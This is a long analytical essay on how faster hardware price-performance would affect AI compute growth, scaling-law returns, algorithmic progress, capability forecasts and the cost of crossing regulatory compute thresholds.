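Huang's claim is about what a fixed budget would buy, not whether budgets will stay fixed. Companies are planning large increases, and Kress expected the five largest cloud companies to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Electricity bills could therefore keep growing even if Huang is right about efficiency.

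Cheaper computing may even increase spending. If a $50 billion site really earns $40 billion a year, its owner has a strong reason to build another, and more productive chips strengthen that reason as long as customers keep buying the output. Owners would stop raising their budgets only when extra compute no longer earned back its cost, or when they ran short of money, power or chips.

The present growth in power use will have to slow fairly soon. If AI's 30 gigawatts doubled every year, they would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. As budgets approach such limits, growth in compute will depend more and more on how much computing each dollar and each watt can provide. Today the constant-cost rate matters less than spending, but it could determine most of the growth in compute in the second half of Huang's decade.

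## How more compute turns into more capable AI

The case for premise 4, that more compute makes AI more capable, began with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's quality to the compute used to train it. They predict steady gains that shrink with each doubling of compute. Since 2024, developers have found further uses for compute and progress has sped up, although better algorithms and data account for a large but uncertain share of that progress.

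### The loss formula

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in ordinary text, a stage called pre-training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, fits the losses (prediction errors) of more than 400 models with the formula

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. These two terms together are the reducible loss.

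Training takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. Substituting D = C ÷ 6N and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best balance:

a × A ÷ N^a = b × B ÷ D^b.

The two terms therefore keep the same ratio as compute grows. If each of them falls by a factor F, then N must grow by F^(1/a), D by F^(1/b) and compute by F^(1/a + 1/b). Turning this around,

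reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab ÷ (a + b)).

The 2022 paper's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give a compute exponent of 0.15, so halving the reducible loss would take about 90 times as much compute. The table applies this to a developer whose budget and energy use stay fixed for ten years, and also shows the result with a later correction of the exponents.

| Constant-cost growth per year | Compute after ten years | Reducible loss left, 2022 exponents | Reducible loss left, corrected exponents |
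|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | 54 times | 54% | 49% |
| 2 times | 1,024 times | 35% | 29% |
| 3 times | 59,049 times | 19% | 14% |

Tripling every year provides far more compute than doubling every year, but it only about halves the loss that remains.

### What researchers have revised since 2022

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) made the correction after recovering 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper. The published formula did not fit them. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The new fit gives exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which raises the compute exponent to 0.18. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 times as much compute, less than the original formula implied. The new fit also implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for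 Chinchilla, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

Other work questions the Chinchilla formula itself. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. *Skaling* (2026) tests a revised formula. On one dataset, the revised formula had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error in the farthest extrapolations when both were fitted to a limited set of runs, but the two did about equally well when fitted to all the runs. Researchers also disagree about how to divide extra compute between model size and the amount of training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published results in which the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.45 and 0.73, depending on the data and method.

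A bigger problem for a ten-year forecast is that very different curves can fit the same training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one produced by the standard method. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If compute doubled every year, that gap would equal four to seven years of growth. Imperfect fitting accounts for part of the range, but on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. A decade of annual doubling requires extrapolating more than a thousandfold, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

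### Why loss is a poor guide to abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used four times as much text. By the corrected formula, that should have lowered the loss by only about 1%. Yet Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

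Scores on a single test usually follow an S-curve as compute grows. They barely move while the test is too hard, then rise quickly and level off near the maximum. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves to about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models predicted the range of newer models' scores with an error below 2%. We can therefore learn a good deal about a model's abilities from its pre-training compute, at least on those tests. In mathematics, however, the best attainable score for the same compute kept rising.

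### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because scores on individual benchmarks level off, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, and gives more weight to success on hard ones. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

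The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that scores rose only 6 points a year for models without this ability, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026, almost exactly on the line extrapolated from earlier reasoning models.

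Dividing the growth in the index by the growth in training compute overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gains came from changes in how developers trained and ran their models. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, so 14 points a year works out to 20 points for each tenfold increase. The same calculation gives only 9 points for models from before September 2024, when those changes began.

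OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. Someone comparing only these two models could wrongly conclude that extra compute makes models worse.

A better method is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Meta trained the models in each Llama family on roughly the same amount of text, so their training compute grew in proportion to their size. In Epoch AI's data, the largest Llama 2 model scores about 15 points more than the smallest, with ten times the compute. For Llama 3.1, the gap is about 14 points with 51 times the compute, or only 8 points per tenfold increase. At these rates, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 6 to 11 points a year, or roughly 40% to 75% of the recent total. The lower end seems more likely, because before reasoning models the frontier rose only 6 points a year even with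 better algorithms. Two families are little evidence, and the scores of the smallest models are quite uncertain, but the effect of compute alone is clearly well above zero and probably well below 14 points a year.

### Compute after pre-training

The scaling laws above cover only pre-training. Developers now also use compute in at least four other ways, and the evidence is much better for the first two.

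One is reinforcement learning, or training on attempts at tasks. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 points on the ECI in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base model mainly by reinforcement learning, scored 140 less than a month later. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than a year. Some of the gain came from R1 reasoning at length, so the extra training alone doesn't account for all of it. OpenAI similarly put more of its effort for GPT-5 into training after pre-training, which helps explain how a model with less total training compute could be so much better.

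A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that use more compute for each answer. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version scored 0.3 points more than the ordinary one for GPT-5, 1.8 more for GPT-5.2, 2.1 more for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 more for GPT-5.5. Three points equal two to three months of progress at the current pace. The returns may be growing, although the uncertainty in each score is about as large as these differences. Unlike training, this method costs extra every time someone uses the model, so cheaper inference would directly lower its cost.

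Running more agents in parallel works well if a task can be split up, or if someone can recognize a correct answer when one of the agents finds it. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the extra attempts are worth much less. Real attempts by copies of one model also tend to fail in the same ways, so the gain is smaller than this formula suggests.

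The world's capacity for agentic inference has grown quickly, so developers can run far more agents than before, but how much this helps their research is less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models duplicated effort by making progress proportional to research output raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, doubling the output would speed up progress by only 41%. Tadepalli also rejects the common assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. An Epoch AI report from July 2026 similarly concludes that the progress of millions of automated researchers may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

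Finally, researchers need compute for experiments. A new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the reverse also happens, so researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, cites a researcher who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and described many ideas that looked good only at small scale. Cheaper compute would allow more and larger tests. There is little public evidence on how much this would speed up progress, because the companies that run these experiments rarely publish them. AI agents seem to be speeding up the programming side of research, which would make a shortage of compute for experiments matter more. In OpenAI's Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

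### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. To put this on the same scale as hardware, researchers define

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain from better algorithms and data.

If new methods reach last year's results with a third of the compute, a developer with the same chips has three times the effective compute, even though the chips perform no more operations than before.

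Estimates of this gain vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates about 3 times a year for pre-training alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 for modern models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates with central values from 3 to 20. Its best guess for all of training is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

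The range is so wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Some methods also assume that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false and could exaggerate the growth rate by up to nine times. Many efficient models also learn from the outputs of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This technique greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but somebody has to train the larger model first, so it doesn't advance the frontier in the same way.

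Even the low estimates of algorithmic progress exceed the measured gains in hardware. At constant spending, if hardware performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, effective compute grows about 4.5 times a year. If performance per dollar instead doubled every year, the lower end of Huang's hope, effective compute would grow 6 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that faster hardware growth adds 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for algorithms spans 1.4, about 11 times as much.

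### The falling price of a given performance

Prices offer another way to compare hardware and algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave the cost of running the whole benchmark, which matters because reasoning models may have a low price per token but use many tokens. The researchers then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that were cheaper or better than any earlier one.

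Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should already keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware, so a fall in price is more likely to reflect technical progress. They divided the open-weight trend by the decline in hardware prices and attributed the rest to algorithms. Dividing the trend for all models by the open-weight trend gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition and other market forces.

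| Benchmark | Total yearly fall in price | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 5.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.43 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.43 times | 3.3 times |

The total is the product of the last three columns. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 21% of the price decline on GPQA-Diamond and 15% on AIME. If hardware had improved twofold a year and sellers had passed on the whole gain, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score would have fallen by a factor of 7.4 a year instead of 5.3.

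The hardware figure of 1.43 appears slightly too high. It comes from treating a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, when the fall is only 23%. Correcting this raises the algorithmic share to about 3.6 times a year, while using the more recent hardware trend of 1.49 lowers it to 3.1. Both changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for algorithms on GPQA-Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

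The choice of models matters more. Among all open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, the GPQA-Diamond price fell only 1.2 times a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Prices also fell 31 times a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7 times in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, there were so few data that the estimate is consistent with no progress.

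Meanwhile, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because developers mostly used the savings from cheaper AI to make it better, through larger models and longer reasoning.

### Algorithms that need scale

Effective compute treats hardware and algorithms as separate factors, but some algorithms help more when there is more compute. Slower hardware growth would therefore also slow algorithmic progress.

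Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at different scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6.

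Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the better balance of model size and training text from the Chinchilla work contributed another 3.7. Together, these changes account for 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years. If the newer account is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from two inventions whose benefits grew as developers added compute.

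However, this result depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trends would have to continue over about five more orders of magnitude of compute. The study also leaves out post-training and includes no experiments on better data. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that data quality probably explains much of the progress, and notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which algorithms that need scale can't easily explain.

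*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps growing, so capabilities would eventually stop improving if compute stayed fixed. But it also suggests that developers may have worked on methods for large scales because they expected more compute. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do.

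In Tadepalli's model, AI makes AI research accelerate in 49% of simulations, even with both compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. The outcome depends mostly on how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed to run automated researchers. Research accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest. However, the model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so it leaves out limits on training and experiments, which algorithms that need scale would make worse.

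### Scarce data, diminishing returns and unchecked work

The loss formula assumes that developers can find enough text. With the corrected exponents, doubling compute every year for ten years would require about 30 times as much text, and tripling it every year would require about 200 times as much. If the amount of text stayed fixed, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the reducible loss, because the formula's third term would not change.

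Developers can work around a shortage of text in several ways. They can repeat text, although the model learns less from each repetition, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition to the formula. They can have models write or rewrite training text. They can also move compute into reinforcement learning, which generates its own data from the model's attempts. The improvement from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 suggests that scarce text need not stop progress, but developers then need good practice tasks, which are expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

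Diminishing returns apply to benchmark scores as well as to loss. According to earlier research that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the compute a model uses to answer, until they level off, so equal gains in score need ever larger increases in compute. The usual reply is that progress has stayed steady because compute has grown exponentially, and the ECI shows no slowdown so far. This is enough for premise 4, which requires only that each multiplication of compute keeps helping. But the logarithmic relationship also means that progress would slow if compute grew more slowly and nothing else made up for it.

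The hardest objection to answer concerns tasks that can't be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection, since mathematics was the subject in which scores kept rising for the same pre-training compute. The ECI can't settle the question because it consists of benchmarks, which also need answers that someone can score, and developers can train models to do well on them.

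Pre-training, however, doesn't need a checker, and it improves many abilities at once. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to other work to some extent, but it gives no estimate of how far. For now, the evidence that more compute brings more ability is much stronger for mathematics and programming than for work such as running a company or choosing a research question, where it can take years to learn whether a decision was good.

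## AI progress under slow and fast constant-cost growth

As long as AI budgets keep rising at their current rate, doubling or tripling compute each year at constant cost would bring the next thousandfold increase in training compute forward by about a year. Once budgets level off, it would bring that increase forward by 7 to 11 years. Huang's claim therefore matters most for forecasts that extend beyond the current spending boom.

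### If spending stops rising

Training compute for frontier models is growing fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Performance per dollar is growing 1.49 times a year, which accounts for 0.17 of those 0.70 orders of magnitude. Higher spending and longer training runs account for the other 0.53.

| Constant-cost growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to a thousandfold increase if spending and run length keep growing | Years if both stay constant |
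|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | 0.17 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, so each figure in the last column is 3 divided by the rate. On a logarithmic scale, constant budgets would slow growth in training compute to 25%, 43% or 68% of its present pace. Even tripling every year would not fully make up for the loss of today's growth in spending.

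These figures assume that buyers receive the whole gain from better hardware, that developers keep devoting the same share of their compute to their largest run, and that there is enough power. If power also stopped growing, and performance per watt rose only 1.34 times a year, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 24 years.

Part of today's growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, and that part will end whatever happens to budgets. Epoch AI estimates that each year since 2018, chips have become 1.41 times as fast, developers have used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs have lasted 1.53 times as long. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027.

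That limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date and uses the technology available when it starts. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of G a year, a run of L years does an amount of effective work proportional to

L ÷ G^L,

which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln G. If algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.49 times, the best length is 8 months. If hardware improved 3 times a year, it would be 5.5 months, so faster hardware would make the largest runs shorter and lose a little of its own benefit.

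If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.5 to 3 times a year, according to a 2025 podcast by Epoch AI. That estimate still includes growth from rising budgets. A developer whose hardware tripled in performance per dollar every year could match that growth without spending more.

The effect on abilities is harder to estimate. Within the Llama families, each tenfold increase in training compute raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 8 to 15 points. At that rate, with constant budgets and hardware improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, compute growth would add 1 to 3 points a year. Doubling compute each year would add 2 to 5 points, and tripling it would add 4 to 7. Compute growth appears to add 6 to 11 points a year now.

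### How long budgets can keep growing

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, argues that progress will slow sharply. It estimates that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing by a factor of 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026, while performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.4. A 2026 system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion and a 2030 system $770 billion. The essay considers such spending unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

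By 2028, training systems would be about 2,000 times as powerful as in 2022. If spending then stopped rising, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. It would take until 2039 if performance per dollar doubled every year, or until 2035 if performance per dollar tripled every year.

Spending has since grown quickly enough to make the 2028 system look affordable. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reports. But spending cannot keep tripling for long from such a high level. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI's spending to $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the five largest cloud companies together are expected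 to invest in 2027.

Developers can also increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but the room for this is limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6 times, they would be using all the world's AI compute within three to four years.

Construction time may also slow growth. Epoch AI has argued that larger projects take longer to build, citing Meta's Hyperion site, with an expected completion date of late 2029 or 2030. But based on more recent data, Epoch AI now puts the construction time for a gigawatt site at about two years and expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

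Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* thought the essay was too pessimistic about hardware costs. One expected most of Nvidia's profit margin to disappear, which would cut the cost of a data center by 30% to 60%. The reply was that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. So far, Nvidia's margin has stayed near 75%.

The commenter who expected Nvidia's margins to shrink also pointed out that AI progress lags behind compute, because developers need time to learn to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. A few years of good progress after budgets level off would therefore be weak evidence that hardware no longer matters.

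### The hardware rates that forecasters assume

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates compute growth for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It projects that compute will grow about 2.25 times a year through 2027, with performance per unit of chip area rising 1.35-fold a year and the chip area produced rising 1.65-fold. The total cost of owning as much computing power as one H100 falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, so computing power per dollar also grows 1.35-fold a year. The power needed to run that much computing falls from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55, an efficiency gain of 1.24 times a year.

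These assumptions have turned out slightly cautious for cost and about right for energy. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, and total compute has grown somewhat more than 2.25 times a year. Dean expected production to slow after 2027, when AI chips would have used up the spare capacity in the most advanced factories. Chip area would then grow only about 1.25 times a year.

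Europe 2031's later *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the AI Futures Project's planned revision, also expects growth in AI compute to slow, from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The world would have about 370 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026.

Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, so its forecast leaves out efficiency gains. Huang's claim would make a large difference here. If gigawatts grow 1.25 times a year and performance per watt grows 1.34 times, computing power grows 1.7 times. If performance per watt doubled each year instead, computing power would grow 2.5 times a year, as fast as sales of AI compute are growing now. This is the strongest argument that rapid hardware progress could keep AI advancing through a slowdown in construction,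 although customers would also have to afford the chips.

Other forecasts extend past trends. In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, it judged that existing trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy could all continue until 2030. It listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from these trends. On its podcast, it expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10^29 operations, a thousand times as many as the largest in 2025.

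*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also extends the past hardware trend but combines it with slower growth in spending.

| Forecast | Hardware improvement assumed | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | 1.35 times a year | 2.25 times a year through 2027, then slower |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 1.4 times a year | 3.55 times a year, falling to 1.4 when spending levels off |
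| Europe 2031 | None, because it counts gigawatts | 2.2 times a year, falling to 1.25 by 2031 |
| Epoch AI | Past trend | Past trend to 2030 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2018–2025 trend in operations per dollar | OpenAI's own spending forecast, slowing from about 2028 |

None of these forecasts assumes a yearly doubling per dollar or per watt. If Huang is right, they all underestimate how much compute will be available in the 2030s.

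### Time horizons with less compute growth

An AI system's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability. The research organization METR found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, which also need compute. Better ideas may become harder to find, so each further gain can need more experiments than the last. After a while, the growth rate of algorithms becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total,

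growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant estimated from past data and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This holds only if time horizons rise by a fixed proportion with each doubling of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this relationship with models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The test supports the relationship but doesn't prove it, because the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models and they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

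Under OpenAI's spending forecast, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

The same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of Huang's rate. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate, so c is close to 1. With constant spending, time horizons would then double about as often as performance per dollar does.

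| Constant-cost growth per year | Time for the horizon to double | Time to go from one working day to one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | 21 months | 7.6 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 4.4 years |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.8 years |
| METR's trend to 2025 | 7 months | 2.6 years |

If hardware performance per dollar tripled every year, AI progress would nearly keep up with METR's trend without any increase in spending. At the measured rate of hardware improvement, progress would be about a third as fast.

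There are two reasons to treat this as an illustration. First, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, but one of its contributors attributes the speed-up to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which has to slow once it makes up most of training compute. Second, the model assumes that compute, not researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress, which excludes the possibility of AI speeding up its own development by doing the research.

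### Whether software could replace hardware growth

Better algorithms already contribute more to effective compute than better chips do. If AI systems take over the research that improves algorithms, each improvement could make those systems better at research and help them find the next one sooner. AI progress could then speed up even if developers bought no more chips.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to estimate how likely this is. It separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better algorithms give AI researchers better taste, but further improvements become harder to find. Progress driven by taste alone accelerates if the first effect is stronger.

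It does so in 38% of the model's simulations, with one contributor's estimates of the inputs. In 17%, each doubling of research speed takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, even an endless series of doublings would then take less than

1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 3.3 years,

so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Taste alone would not cause a runaway acceleration in that case, but the full model also includes more compute and better coding, which shorten the wait.

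The main argument against acceleration through software is that experiments need compute, however fast AI systems write the code for them. In the AI Futures model, unlimited coding labor would speed up research by a factor of 2 to 201, with 90% confidence. Hardware would limit research almost as soon as coding was automated if the factor were near the low end, while developers could make a lot of progress with the chips they had if it were near the high end.

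Even when compute is the limit, research grows more slowly than compute. The model allows for these diminishing returns by raising experimental compute to the power 0.65. With unlimited coders and constant budgets, the volume of useful experiments would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year at the measured hardware rate, 1.6 if performance per dollar doubled each year and 2.0 if it tripled. Fast hardware would therefore also help a developer that relied on software for its progress.

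One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half, partly because developers would learn to make better use of what they had. But they would still need some compute and time to train frontier models with the new algorithms before those models improved.

Mathematics suggests what AI can do when experiments don't limit progress. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, a researcher said they would not be surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI in November 2026. This is strong evidence that AI can do difficult research, but a computer can check a proof without training a new model. Much of AI research has no test that takes so little compute, so AI could speed it up less.

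How much the hardware rate matters in these scenarios depends on when AI automates most AI research. If that happens before budgets level off, constant-cost growth will have contributed little to it. If it hasn't happened by the early 2030s, slow hardware progress could delay it for many years. In the AI Futures model, slower projected growth in compute and staff delayed one milestone, an AI far more productive than the best human programmers, by about a year. Accounting for the compute needed for experiments added about another year.

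### AI-designed chips

AI could also design better chips, which could then be used to train AI systems that improve the chips further. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes this feedback by making hardware progress depend on research effort, including research by AI, so it has no fixed hardware rate to compare with Huang's. The AI Futures model leaves the feedback out, and one contributor compensated by forecasting faster progress after automation.

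Chips take much longer than software to benefit from better design methods. Nvidia has to anticipate customers' needs two or three years ahead, so chips designed with a better method introduced in 2027 might not reach data centers in volume until 2029 or 2030. Replacing the chips already there would take several more years. Dean expected AI-assisted design to raise the average efficiency of new chips in 2027 from 2.2 times that of an H100 to only 2.4 times, mostly through chips specialized for inference.

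In the longer run, AI could shorten the time between chip generations. At 1.49 times a year, a two-year generation brings a gain of 2.2 times. To reach a yearly doubling, Nvidia would have to deliver that gain every 14 months. Automating design alone may not be enough, because part of each gain comes from new manufacturing processes, which TSMC introduces on its own schedule. Factory capacity would also limit how many new chips anyone could buy. Dean put the growth in capacity for the most advanced processes at around 15% a year.

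AI-designed chips could therefore plausibly speed up hardware progress in the 2030s, but they can do little to make Huang's claim true in its first five years. A software breakthrough would reach users sooner and might later help with chip design, so the two speedups could add to each other.

### The falling cost of a fixed training run

Fast constant-cost growth would let many more organizations afford training runs as large as today's largest. Developers rarely disclose the size of these runs, but *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could complete a run of about 4 × 10^27 operations in three and a half months. If each Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and runs at 40% utilization, this would take 1.1 billion GPU-hours. At $1.84 an hour, the estimated cost of owning a GB200, the run would cost about $2 billion,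 excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

| Budget | Wait at 1.49 times a year | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7.5 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| $10 million | 13 years | 7.6 years | 4.8 years |
| $1 million | 19 years | 11 years | 6.9 years |

At the measured rate, a well-funded university could not afford this run until about 2040. If performance per dollar tripled every year, the university could afford it in 2031. Companies that rent chips would pay more and wait longer, especially during a shortage.

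The hardware rate makes less difference when the goal is the same abilities rather than the same amount of compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a model as good as the one from the $2 billion run would cost $1 million to train after 5.1 years at the measured hardware rate, 4.2 years with annual doubling and 3.5 years with annual tripling.

Cheaper training runs are a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The United States chose a threshold of 10^26 for its AI Diffusion Framework, which it has since abandoned.

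On the assumptions used for the Abilene run, 10^25 operations now cost about $5.1 million. By the end of 2034, they would cost $210,000 if performance per dollar kept improving at the measured rate, $20,000 if it doubled every year and $780 if it tripled. At $780, a hobbyist could afford to exceed the compute threshold that lawmakers set for the most advanced developers.

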